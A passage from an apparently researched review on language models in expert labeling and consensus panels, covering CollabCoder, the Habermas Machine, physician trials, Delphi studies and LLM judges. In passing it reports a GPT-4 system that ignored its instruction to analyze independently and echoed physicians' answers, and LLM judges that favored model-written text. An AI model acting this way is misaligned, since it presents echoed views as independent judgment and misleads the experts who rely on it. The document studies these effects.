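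Sixteen people tested CollabCoder in pairs. Two called themselves experts in qualitative analysis, and eleven were beginners or had no experience. Each pair coded 15 book reviews with CollabCoder and 15 with Atlas.ti Web, a commercial program. Discussions took about 24 minutes with CollabCoder and 11 with Atlas.ti, but the pairs covered all 15 codes with CollabCoder and only 4.5 on average with Atlas.ti. Discussion was therefore more thorough with CollabCoder, although the time per discussed code fell from about 2.4 minutes to 1.6. The side-by-side display may explain much of the difference, but no pair used it without the model, so the study can't separate their effects.

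Kappa was close to 1 with CollabCoder and 0.06 with Atlas.ti. This comparison is nearly meaningless because CollabCoder replaces both coders' codes with the one they settled on, which guarantees that they agree.

On average, 68.5% of a pair's final codes came from GPT-3.5's suggestions, but the share ranged from 5% for one pair to 100% for three. When the participants had worked alone, they had chosen the model's suggestions for 76% of their codes. Two coders comparing their work were therefore often comparing one model suggestion with another, so similar codes didn't necessarily mean that they had independently read a review the same way.

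One pair accepted every suggestion from the model, both when working alone and when working together, to finish quickly. Gao and colleagues regard this as a failure of the process, in which the model was supposed to mediate between two human interpretations. The participants had less reason to care about the result than physicians labeling medical advice would, but experts also work under time pressure.

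Gao, Choo and colleagues (2023) built *CoAIcoder*, an earlier tool with a similar name, around a small text classifier rather than a large language model. They made the classifier with Rasa, an open-source toolkit for chatbots, and retrained it continually on the codes that coders had typed so far. It could suggest up to five existing codes for a passage, but it couldn't write a new code or a summary. The experiment therefore tests what happens when coders share a source of suggestions, not how well a language model summarizes.

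The 64 participants were new to qualitative analysis and received about 15 minutes of training. They worked in 32 pairs on transcripts of mock job interviews. Eight pairs had no model. In another eight, each coder had a separate model that learned only from that person's codes. In the other 16, the two coders shared a model that learned from both of them, and they worked either one after the other or at the same time. Each pair then discussed its codes and wrote a shared codebook, which the two coders applied separately to a new transcript.

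| Average per pair | No model | Separate models | Shared model, in turn | Shared model, at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of coding before the discussion | 19.0 | 18.1 | 16.1 | 17.7 |
| Kappa before the discussion | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Kappa on the new transcript | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Different codes before the discussion | 14.9 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| Different codes in the shared codebook | 6.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 6.1 |

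Before the discussion, pairs with a shared model agreed more and used fewer different codes, probably because the model passed one coder's ideas to the other. The gain in agreement was statistically significant only for coders who worked at the same time. Those who worked in turn were significantly faster than coders without a model and produced less varied codes.

After the discussion, the four groups did not differ significantly. Sharing a model led pairs to agree earlier, but the other pairs reached agreement anyway by talking, and the final codebooks were no less varied. But groups of eight pairs are too small to rule out a lasting loss of variety. The early loss could also matter more on an expert panel, which can discuss the kidney argument only if someone raises it. A nephrologist who first sees a colleague's category "normal dose, safe" among the suggestions might never write down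 a separate one.

### The Habermas Machine

The largest test of model-written group statements concerned citizens' political opinions, not labels. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reported experiments in which 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The researchers named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

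Participants usually worked in groups of five and never talked to each other. Each person first wrote a short opinion in private. One language model then drafted many candidate statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. Both were versions of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model that the researchers had trained further on earlier participants' responses. A simulated election combined the predicted rankings, using a rule that prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

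The participants then ranked a few of the best candidates themselves. They wrote critiques of the winner, and the system used these to draft new candidates in the same way. After ranking the new candidates, participants chose between the first winner and the revised one, and preferred the revised one in 64% to 68% of cases. To check that people weren't just rewarding their own extra effort, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the new statements were drafted without the critiques. Participants ranked these lower.

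A labeling panel could use the same procedure to draft a guideline. But the system selects the statement it predicts members will endorse, which may not be the most accurate. It can't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. If two physicians misremember how ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril, a draft that repeats their mistake may well win the simulated election.

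#### Comparison with human mediators

In 75 other groups, a sixth participant acted as mediator and wrote a statement from the members' opinions. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for its greater length. The human mediators took several minutes to write a statement, compared with seconds for the machine.

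This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and it provides little evidence of how the model would compare with a professional who knows the subject. The comparison also covered only the first draft, because the human mediators never got to revise theirs.

#### Did it change people's minds?

The procedure made groups more united. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side grew from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not become more united, so the statements or the critiques must have caused the change. The effect may not have required a machine, because an exploratory analysis found a similar one when participants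 preferred the human mediator's statement.

This convergence might be the goal in a debate on the voting age, but on a labeling panel it would be a rise in agreement without any evidence of greater accuracy. The people who converged had only been asked to approve a text. Experts who vote on a summary may likewise change their labels, even if nobody intended the summary to persuade them.

If one model drafts for many panels, it could also move them all in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, representative of the UK population, discussed the same nine questions in separate groups. Opinions across the groups shifted clearly on two questions and more marginally on three. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers looked for signs that the model had caused such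 shifts by favoring one side, and found no significant relationship between the slant of the statements and the movement of opinion. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the assembly had no comparison groups without the model.

#### What happened to minority views

To find out how much the minority counted, the researchers converted every opinion and statement into a numerical representation of its meaning. They then placed each on a line from "disagree" to "agree" and estimated the weight w in

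position of the statement = w × position of the minority + (1 − w) × position of the majority

The weight a statement gives to the minority's view, w, would be 0 if the statement only repeated the majority's view. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and w was 0.29 for the first statements. It rose to 0.36 after the critiques, so the revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight than their share of the group. Even so, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

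This is good evidence that the machine didn't ignore minorities. But the measure shows which way a statement leans, not which arguments it contains. A text could have the right position between "safe" and "unsafe" without mentioning kidneys. The measure is also imprecise, since the estimated position of an opinion explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly its author agreed or disagreed.

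Proportional weight may also be the wrong standard for experts. It suits citizens debating the voting age because they have an equal claim to influence the decision, but physicians differ in how much they know about kidney disease. A summary that gives the nephrologist on a three-physician panel one-third of the weight would treat the panelists fairly as voters but could still underplay the best argument.

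### Is a faithful summary neutral?

An accurate summary of a disagreement isn't necessarily neutral. In the ibuprofen case, a model could write, "Two of three physicians consider the answer safe, while one raises a risk that affects some patients." It could also write, "The kidney specialist warns of possible kidney injury, which the family doctor's reason does not address." Both sentences are accurate and neither recommends a label, but the first makes the kidney specialist's concern look minor and the second makes it look decisive. None of the experiments above varied a summary's wording while keeping the underlying positions the same, so they don't show how strongly the wording would affect experts.

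Many summaries are also inaccurate. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), on model-written summaries of parliamentary debates, distinguishes inclusion bias, where summaries systematically omit some groups, from hallucination bias, where they attribute invented or misplaced content to members of certain groups. A physician can easily spot a view that the model has wrongly attributed to them, but an omission is harder to notice, especially for colleagues who never saw the original comment.

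The best evidence that models omit some views comes from large collections of opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Participants indicated whether they considered their own view a minority view. Every language model in the comparison represented these self-identified minority views less well than the other views.

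A model can't condense 1,000 opinions into a short text without losing something, and a fair summary may give more space to common views. A summary of three physicians' opinions has room for each one's reason, so the finding doesn't show that a model would drop the nephrologist's argument. It is more worrying for a Delphi study with hundreds of comments, where a rare objection might come from the only specialist.

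*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that model-written summaries also change with the order in which the model receives the contributions. A summary of a debate could give some speakers less space because of when they spoke. On a labeling panel, the nephrologist's influence might depend on whether the software lists the physicians alphabetically or in the order they finished.

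Human summarizers distort discussions too. *A 4-Site Public Deliberation Project on the Acceptability of Youth Self-Consent* examined how trained facilitators led public discussions about whether young people should be able to consent on their own to HIV prevention trials. The facilitators were supposed to help participants find common ground, but they often presented their own view of the consensus without first asking participants what they thought they had agreed on. Their long summaries left participants little opportunity to describe the agreement themselves.

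In the Habermas Machine experiments, outside raters found no significant difference between human and machine statements in whether they summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The raters thought the human statements were more likely to express the writer's personal opinion. A model can therefore be as fair as an amateur mediator or fairer, at least in a group of five.

The remaining difference is scale. A human summarizer who habitually plays down rare risks affects the panels they serve, and a colleague may summarize the next panel differently. If a dataset team uses one model for every panel, the same habit can affect thousands of items. But the team can also give the model the same comments in a different order and check whether the kidney argument disappears, which is hard to do with a person who has already read them.

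## Is a panel more accurate when the model gives its own opinion?

A model that serves as a panel member gives its own label, which counts alongside the experts' labels, whereas a summarizer can influence the panel without giving one. The model's label could make the panel more accurate if the model is better at the task, or if it makes different mistakes, which the other members can outvote. In the largest study, software combined separate diagnoses from physicians and models, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. In a smaller trial, physicians did better with a model's opinion than without it, but no better than the model alone. Delphi studies with model members mostly measured whether the model agreed with experts, which doesn't show whether the model or the experts were correct.

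### What an extra vote can add

Suppose each of the three physicians labels 80% of chatbot answers correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one physician's mistake on an item makes the others no more likely to err on it. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The panel is right 89.6% of the time, although no member does better than 80%. The gain comes from items where one physician is wrong and the other two outvote them.

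Physicians who learned from the same textbooks and read the same vague guideline will sometimes make the same mistakes. If all three share a single judgment on half of the items, the panel is no more accurate than one physician on that half, and its overall accuracy falls to 84.8%. If they share a single judgment on every item, the panel's accuracy is 80%, the same as one physician's.

Correlated errors can remove much of the accuracy that a panel gains from majority voting. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI assistance were right 67.8% of the time on average. Three independent raters of that accuracy would reach 75.6% by majority vote. Committees assembled from participants' answers reached only 70.5%, so correlated errors removed about two-thirds of the possible gain.

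The same arithmetic shows how much accuracy a model's vote might add to the panel of three physicians. In the table, every voter is right 80% of the time, the physicians err independently of one another and of the models, and a coin flip decides ties.

| Panel | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| Three physicians | 89.6% |
| Three physicians and one model | 89.6% |
| Three physicians and two models that err independently | 94.2% |
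| Three physicians and two copies of one model that always agree | 89.6% |

A single extra vote can't overturn a unanimous panel. It can only turn a two-to-one split into three to one or into a tie, and with equally accurate voters the ties cancel out any benefit. A better model would help: if it were right 90% of the time, the panel of four would reach 92%. (A team could also let the model decide only the split votes, but that would make it an adjudicator.)

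Two models help much more than one if they err independently, but a second copy of the same model adds nothing because it repeats the first one's vote. Real models fall between these cases, so the number of models on a panel is a poor guide to how much they add.

### Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias

Some panels give scores instead of choosing between two labels. The usual argument for adding a rater then rests on the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between the items and not from the raters' individual errors. If one rater has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability

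ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the average of two raters has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of three has a reliability of 0.75. Averaging preserves the differences between items but partly cancels the raters' individual errors, because those errors go in different directions.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share. Suppose that the physicians and a model all score chatbot answers for safety from 1 to 5, and all of them score answers that omit a kidney warning one point too high. The average for those answers is also one point too high. Because the raters agree on the extra point, the formula treats it as a real difference between items. A panel can therefore have a reliability close to 1 and still be wrong about every such answer.

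In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026) use the formula to argue that averaging in a model's review will make decisions about conference abstracts more reliable. Their study compared ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 14 senior researchers at a children's hospital. Each abstract received scores from two of the researchers on seven criteria, and each model scored all 160 abstracts with the same rubric. The study didn't test a panel that combined researchers and models, so the improvement is a prediction.

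The formula assumes that the new rater is interchangeable with the old ones, and the results give some reason to doubt this. On the overall score, agreement among the three models was 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between a model and the human reviewers ranged from 0.38 for Gemini to 0.55 for Claude. The two calculations differ slightly, so the gap is approximate. The models may have agreed with one another because they applied the rubric more consistently, or because they shared habits that the human reviewers did not.

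Gemini's agreement with the human reviewers on an abstract's likely impact was only 0.04. Adding a rater who agrees so little with the others can make the average score less reliable. For example, if two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.5 and a third reviewer's scores are unrelated to either, the average correlation among the three is 0.17. The formula gives a reliability of 0.375 for all three, down from 0.67 for the first two alone.

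The models also differed in leniency. Compared with the human average, ChatGPT scored abstracts 0.24 points higher on the five-point scale and Gemini 0.42 points higher, while Claude scored them 0.02 points lower. Averaging Gemini's score with those of two human reviewers would raise an abstract's score by 0.14 points on average. This doesn't matter if a committee accepts the top 50 abstracts and Gemini has scored them all, but a similar increase would let more answers pass if a labeling team marks every answer above a fixed score as "safe". The human reviewers agreed only poorly to moderately with one another, so it is unclear which scores were too high or too low.

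Each model scored the 160 abstracts within ten minutes for less than a dollar. Liu and colleagues estimate that the human reviews took 16 hours.

### When physicians see the model's opinion

A model's opinion can also change the experts' own answers. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The participants had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Physicians who didn't know whose answers they were reading graded the responses with a 19-point rubric. Only the final diagnosis had a predefined correct answer, so the rest of the score depended on the graders' judgment.

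The researchers built their system by giving GPT-4 a long prompt, without training it further. They randomly assigned groups of participants to one of two orders:

- **Model first.** The 27 physicians in this group pasted in the case and read the model's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers.
- **Model second.** The other 43 physicians first answered with their usual resources, such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted in the case together with their answers, read the model's analysis, and kept or revised what they had written.

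The model also wrote a synthesis of the two opinions, a table that listed each diagnosis, whether the physician, the model or both had proposed it, and a short critique. The table highlighted where the two agreed and disagreed. Physicians in the model-second group were supposed to see it automatically, while those in the model-first group could ask for it. Both groups could then discuss the case with the model.

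| | Average score | Difference from usual resources (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources | 75% | – |
| Model first | 85% | +9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| Model second | 82% | +6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Model alone | 87% | – |

The trial had no separate group that used only the usual resources. The 75% comes from the answers the model-second group gave before seeing the model's. The gain of 6.8 points is therefore a before-and-after comparison, and some of it might have come from looking at the case again. The gain of 9.9 points is more reliable because it compares two randomly assigned groups, though physicians who expected to revise their answers may have put less effort into the first attempt.

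#### Did the order matter?

On the total score, the model-first group did 3 points better than the model-second group. The interval runs from 1.7 points worse to 7.6 points better, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference and could have missed a smaller one.

The model-first group did score 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most directly. This was one of several secondary results and the interval is wide, so the finding needs replication. The model-first group also spent slightly less time on each case, 631 seconds compared with 688, but this difference was not statistically significant.

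When physicians saw the model's opinion after giving their own answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

#### Physicians with the model did no better than the model

The model alone had the highest average score, although its lead over the physicians who used it was not statistically significant. The article gives this score as 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract, apparently by rounding the median of 89.5%. There is no sign that the physicians improved on the model's accuracy. To beat the model, they would have had to recognize its mistakes, keep their own answers in those cases, and accept its advice in the others.

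This comparison is less certain than the others because the model's score comes from only 30 responses to the same six cases. Written cases also suit a model, since they supply the patient's history and test results, which a physician in a clinic would have to gather.

Everett and colleagues credit their system's design for the physicians' improvement. In an earlier trial with the same cases, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians an ordinary chat model and found no significant benefit. The new system may well be better, but its users also had more practice with generative AI. In the new trial, 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier one. The new trial had no group that saw the model's opinion without access to the synthesis, so it can't show how much the synthesis helped.

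#### The model's answer moved toward the physician's

In the model-second group, the model received the physician's answers in the same message as the case. Its prompt instructed it to analyze the case independently before considering those answers. The researchers noticed that it did not seem to follow this instruction, so they checked a sample of 58 analyses, half from each group.

In the model-second group, 14 of 29 supposedly independent analyses (48%) contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. In the model-first group, where the model had seen no physician's answers, analyses of the same cases contained all three in only 1 of 29 comparisons (3%). All of the physician's next steps appeared in 52% of the analyses when the model had seen them and in 24% when it had not. The difference for diagnoses is too large to dismiss as noise, although the sample covered just two of the six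 cases and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether two diagnoses matched.

A physician who reads such an analysis may take it as independent confirmation, when the model has partly repeated what the physician wrote. The same could happen on a labeling panel. If the prompt includes the nephrologist's "unsafe" label and the model also answers "unsafe", the panel seems to have two votes for that label but may have little more than one independent judgment. Telling the model to ignore the label isn't enough, so the software should withhold it until the model has answered.

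#### From one physician to a panel

Everett and colleagues tested physicians one at a time. Improving each physician doesn't necessarily improve a panel, because three physicians who read the same advice may start making the same mistakes.

Suppose three physicians are each right on 75% of yes-or-no labels and err independently. Their majority vote is right 84.4% of the time. A model's advice then raises each physician's accuracy to 85%, but all three now always choose the same label. The majority is therefore also right 85% of the time, so the panel gains less than one point even though each physician gained ten. If the advised physicians still erred independently, the panel would be right 93.9% of the time. These accuracies are invented and don't come from the trial, which used rubric scores.

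Advice can also make errors less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* studied a predictive AI system for cancer diagnosis, not a language model. When participants had the AI's help during the task, a measure of how often they made the same errors fell from 47.1 to 25.7. Majority voting then improved accuracy more than it did without AI. The AI may have corrected mistakes that many people made on the same difficult cases, leaving more scattered mistakes. If its own errors had been convincing, participants might have copied them instead. A team that shows its experts a model's opinion would therefore need to measure both how accurate each expert becomes and how often the experts make the same errors.

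### Combining answers given separately

The alternative is to keep the experts and the model apart and let software combine their answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practice on each other's cases. The independent reference for each case was its author's diagnosis, which an editorial board of medical professionals had checked before other users saw the case.

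Physicians had already submitted 40,762 answers, each with one diagnosis or a ranked list. About 60% of these physicians were residents. The researchers gave the same cases to five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses in order. Neither group saw the other's answers.

#### How the software combined them

The software first matched each diagnosis to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same answer. It then gave each diagnosis points for every list that contained it: one for first place, a half for second, a third for third, and so on. It multiplied these points by a weight that reflected how accurate the list's source had been on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

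Suppose a patient with chest pain has a blood clot in the lung. One physician lists the clot first. Another lists pneumonia first and the clot second. The model lists a heart attack first, an inflamed heart lining second and the clot third. With equal weights, the clot scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 points, and no other diagnosis scores more than 1. The clot ranks first overall, even though two of the three sources put something else first, because it appears on all three lists and each wrong diagnosis appears on only one.

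#### How much the combination gained

One physician combined with one model was more accurate than either alone. Adding a model to a larger group of physicians also improved accuracy in nearly every comparison, and adding one of the two best models improved it more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually made the group slightly more accurate.

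Adding a single physician's answer also improved all five models, even though four of them outperformed the average physician. The best model improved the least, so newer and more accurate models might gain less from a physician's answer than these did.

In the published results, an individual physician's list included the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases, and the best model's list included it in 66%. The model's list appears to have included it in about half of the cases that the physician missed. By this rough estimate, a perfect way of combining the two lists would have found the correct diagnosis in about 76% of cases, but the actual method may have found it in fewer.

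By the same figures, the physician and the model both missed the diagnosis in 24% of cases. This would have been about 17% if their errors had been independent, and 34% if the physician had missed every case that the model missed. Their errors therefore overlapped more than chance would predict, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone.

Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to differences between human and model errors. When a model's list lacked the correct diagnosis, an individual physician still named it in 30% to 38% of cases, most often in first place. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong diagnosis. Pairs of models did so more often. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a second voter that repeats the first one's mistakes adds little.

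#### Would this work for labels?

Part of this advantage depends on the number of possible answers. The study's vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong diagnoses can be split among many of them while correct ones add up. When the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", two raters who are both wrong always give the same label. A model can still help then if it makes mistakes on different items than the other raters, but the result probably applies better to tasks with many categories or free-text answers than to the ibuprofen case.

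The platform's editors may also have chosen cases for their teaching value. Zöller and colleagues note that these cases may underrepresent the common, straightforward ones in everyday practice, and they regard the improvement as a likely upper limit. A labeling team that works mostly on easy items would have fewer errors to correct.

The combination beat the model in this study but not in the trial by Everett and colleagues. That doesn't show that physicians should never see the model's opinion, because the studies differ in their cases, scoring and size, and neither compared the two arrangements on the same items. The stronger practical argument for separate answers is that they record what each expert thought without the model. A team can then measure how much the errors overlap and change the weights later. If the physicians saw the model's opinion first, the team can't recover their independent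 labels.

### Models on Delphi panels

Researchers have also tried models as members of Delphi panels, which usually deal with questions that have no answer key. Nello and colleagues describe an experiment by Pérez Gálvez and colleagues in which panels that included models as well as experts reached agreement faster. Most of these studies can't check whether the panel was right, so they measure how closely the model matches the experts.

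In the first of three steps in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions that six earlier expert groups had settled, on subjects such as concussion, low back pain and high blood pressure. The researchers told it to use only public sources from before each group had met. Its answers fully matched the published conclusions on 38 of 40 points (95%). The article's discussion instead gives the result as 84% of 32 items, with no explanation for the difference.

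In the second step, six newly recruited sleep specialists and the model separately rated 20 statements about chronic insomnia. The model was on the same side as the majority of specialists on 19 (again 95%). The exception was a statement about a newer class of sleeping pills. The specialists were cautious because long-term data were limited, while the model endorsed the pills without qualification based on short-term results.

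The third step came closest to a mixed panel. The model and six senior experts answered detailed questionnaires on endurance training, and the model and another six answered questionnaires on strength training. The model differed from the experts on 4 of 159 strength-training topics. In the endurance study, it chose "neutral" or "unsure" much less often than the experts, although its written reasons often mentioned conditions and exceptions. Speed and Metwally say that the model helped the panels settle on their main arguments sooner, but there was no panel without the model for comparison.

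One facilitator judged whether the model's reasoning matched the experts', so the agreement rate depends partly on one person's reading. Independent judges need to check it, though they might reach a similar result. Both authors did the work at Google, which makes Gemini and funded the study.

#### Agreement may come from shared sources

The main problem is that a model may agree with experts because its training data included what they read or wrote. Telling Gemini to ignore later publications limits what it looks up and cites, but doesn't erase what it learned in training. The six sets of conclusions appeared between 2012 and 2024, so some of them may have been in its training data.

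Kermansaravi, Salminen and colleagues (2025) state this objection to their own study in *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications*. In June 2025, they asked 11 models to answer "agree" or "disagree" to 31 statements about combining weight-loss drugs with weight-loss surgery, all of which an international expert panel had approved in 2024. For each statement, they averaged the percentage of experts who supported it with the percentage of models that did. The resulting grade matched the experts' original grade for 29 of the 31 statements, which they report as 93% concordance.

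Kermansaravi and colleagues warn that such agreement is not evidence of objectivity and may only reflect overlap between the published evidence and the models' training data or search results. The models may even have been trained on the consensus document. The researchers treat the 11 models as related systems rather than independent voters, since some share a design or training data. The researchers had also sat on the original expert panel, which gave them a stake in the result.

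The test was also easy to pass. The models answered "agree" in all but about three of 341 answers. A program that always answered "agree" would have left 30 of the 31 grades unchanged and scored higher than the models. The article reports a kappa of 0.81 among the models, but its published percentages imply only about 0.06, because nearly all of the agreement would be expected by chance. A better test would have included plausible statements that the experts had rejected.

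#### How model votes can strengthen a weak claim

Counting model votes as expert opinion can change a statement's grade. One statement was that combining drugs with endoscopic treatment, which doctors perform through a flexible tube, can increase the benefit. It earned a C because only 74% of the experts agreed. All 11 models agreed, which raised the average to 87% and the grade to a B.

The models mostly cited small pilot studies, case series and reviews. Kermansaravi and colleagues found no high-quality randomized trials that clearly showed the added benefit, and they still consider the experts' C defensible. The models pointed to early research that the panel might want to read, but that research was too weak to justify the higher grade. Because the method gave the models half the total weight, their unanimity outweighed the doubts of a quarter of the experts.

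For future panels, the researchers propose showing model answers to the experts as outside evidence rather than counting them as votes. When a model disagreed with the experts, they would check the cited studies. This would keep a model's summary of the literature from making a claim seem to have more experts behind it than it does, though the experts could still anchor on the model's answer.

### Consensus without accuracy

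A panel entirely of models can agree even more easily. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) repeated a Delphi study in which 24 experts had answered 180 questions about how AI would change pathology by 2030. Each new panel consisted of five runs of one model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3). The researchers tried each model at three temperatures, a setting that controls how much its answers vary from run to run.

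The human experts had reached consensus on 78.3% of the questions, and the model panels did so on 83% to 100%, depending on the model and temperature. Llama 3 reached 100% at temperature zero, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. Five runs at that setting produce nearly the same answer each time, so they would agree whether it was right or wrong.

The ratings often differed from the experts'. At temperature zero, Llama 3's answers differed significantly from the human panel's on 46% of the questions, even though its runs agreed perfectly with each other. The experts may also be wrong about some of these forecasts, and nobody can score them all until 2030. Pantanowitz and colleagues therefore say that higher consensus among model runs reflects internal consistency and is not evidence of greater validity.

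Higher temperatures reduced consensus and brought more answers within statistical range of the experts'. The researchers suggest that extra "creativity" made the answers more realistic. A simpler explanation for part of this may be that when five answers vary more, it is harder to show that they differ from the experts' ratings, even if they are no closer on average.

Llama 3 at temperature zero reached consensus on all 39 questions on which the human panel had failed to reach it. On a labeling panel, items like these most need a reason for each label or a clearer guideline, but five matching model votes would make them look settled.

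## Can the model settle disagreements between experts?

The experts on a panel can outvote a model member, but a model adjudicator's label replaces theirs unless an expert intervenes.

Teams involve experts at different points. The model can propose a final label for each disputed item, which the experts then confirm or change. It can also settle the disputes alone and send the experts only the items where its confidence is low. In a third arrangement, two or more models label every item without a panel labeling them first, and an expert settles the items on which the models disagree. The ibuprofen answer would then reach a physician only if one model labeled it "safe" and another "unsafe".

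### If the model's verdict replaced the panel's

A team could also replace the experts with models. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) examined this option at a German university hospital by comparing six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, with panels of clinical experts. Both evaluated German texts, including summaries of medical reports and nursing notes, discharge summaries and letters to cancer patients.

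| Panel's task | What would change with a model in its place |
|---|---|
| Rate a text on several criteria | 57.2% of ratings would fall into a different category |
| Choose the better of two discharge summaries | 41.7% of the winners would change |
| Flag clinical errors | 10.2% of the errors would go unnoticed |

A developer who let the model choose between two summaries would do only slightly better than chance, since a coin toss would change about half of the winners. The figure for ratings is harder to interpret because a one-point shift counts as much as a larger one. But the model also rated texts too highly on succinctness and accuracy, which could lead a hospital to overlook wordy or inaccurate summaries.

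The 10.2% figure for missed errors, though it looks more reassuring, depends heavily on the model and prompt. Across different combinations, the share of harmful passages caught ranged from 13% to 90%. The combination that caught the most agreed least with the experts overall, presumably because it flagged many harmless passages.

The audit found two biases that matter for any model choosing between competing answers. When Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the models reversed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases. These reversals favored the model-written summary much more often than the human-written one. Software can randomize the order, but this wouldn't remove a preference for model-written text. Larger commercial models may have weaker biases, but a team would have to test this on its own material.

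An adjudicator may also add little to a simple vote. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews*, Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026) used several models to find relevant studies for 28 medical literature reviews. In one version, a separate, more powerful model read the others' answers and reasons and gave the verdict. Averaging the original models' scores ranked the relevant studies higher and cost less. Because all the competing answers came from models, the experiment doesn't show how well a model would weigh a nephrologist's reason against a family doctor's.

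### The model proposes and the experts confirm

The closest thing to a test on real expert disagreements comes from radiology. Shin, Park and colleagues had three chatbots answer simulated patients' questions about radiology reports (*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, 2026). Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each answer from 1 (a clinically significant error) to 3 (accurate and complete) and gave a written reason for the score. Three radiologists then scored 1,200 of the answers without seeing Gemini's scores.

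A senior radiologist joined the other three to settle disagreements. This four-member panel saw the model's scores and reasons before it set the reference labels, so the final labels, unlike the radiologists' first scores, are not independent of the model.

The effect was largest in 65 cases that the researchers call discordant. Agreement among the radiologists on these cases rose from 0.13 before the panel met to 0.85 afterwards on Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance as kappa does. The panel settled on the model's score in about 90% of these cases and overruled it in six, usually because the model had penalized acceptable wording. In many cases, a majority of the three radiologists may already have agreed with the model's score, so the 90% doesn't show how often the model changed the outcome.

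Some of the changes were probably real corrections. In ten cases, radiologists lowered their scores after recognizing serious errors or omissions that the model had pointed out. The model cited passages in the radiology report to support its reasons, so the experts could check them. In one case, the experts had disagreed about an answer to a trauma patient's question, but they all gave it the lowest score after the review exposed a dangerous omission.

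But no panel discussed the same cases without the model. Four specialists who revisit their disagreements together would probably agree more anyway, especially with a senior colleague present. Shin and colleagues call the model a "consensus harmonizer", which fits the results better than their other term, "objective arbiter". No evidence independent of the panel and the model shows that the new labels were more accurate.

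The researchers then evaluated the same model against the final labels and found that it matched 90.5% of them. This evaluation is partly circular, but the effect on the total is limited. Even if the model had been wrong in all 59 discordant cases where it matched the panel, it would still have matched 85.6% of the 1,200 labels.

The model still differed from the final label on about 114 answers, and apparently only six of these were among the 65 discordant cases. On most of the others, the radiologists had probably agreed with one another from the start. If so, the panel sided with the model mainly when its own members were split, which is when the nephrologist's objection would be most at risk.

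A direct test would randomly assign disputed items to panels that see the model's proposal or panels that don't, then compare both sets of labels with an independent reference. None of the studies discussed here did this, so it is still unknown whether a model's proposal makes the settled labels more accurate.

### The model decides and passes on what it is unsure about

Experts save little time if they have to confirm every proposal. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) let the model make most of the decisions. They needed reference annotations for 23 clinical trial protocols. These documents specify who can join a trial, what treatment participants get and when they have to visit the clinic, and can be more than 100 pages long.

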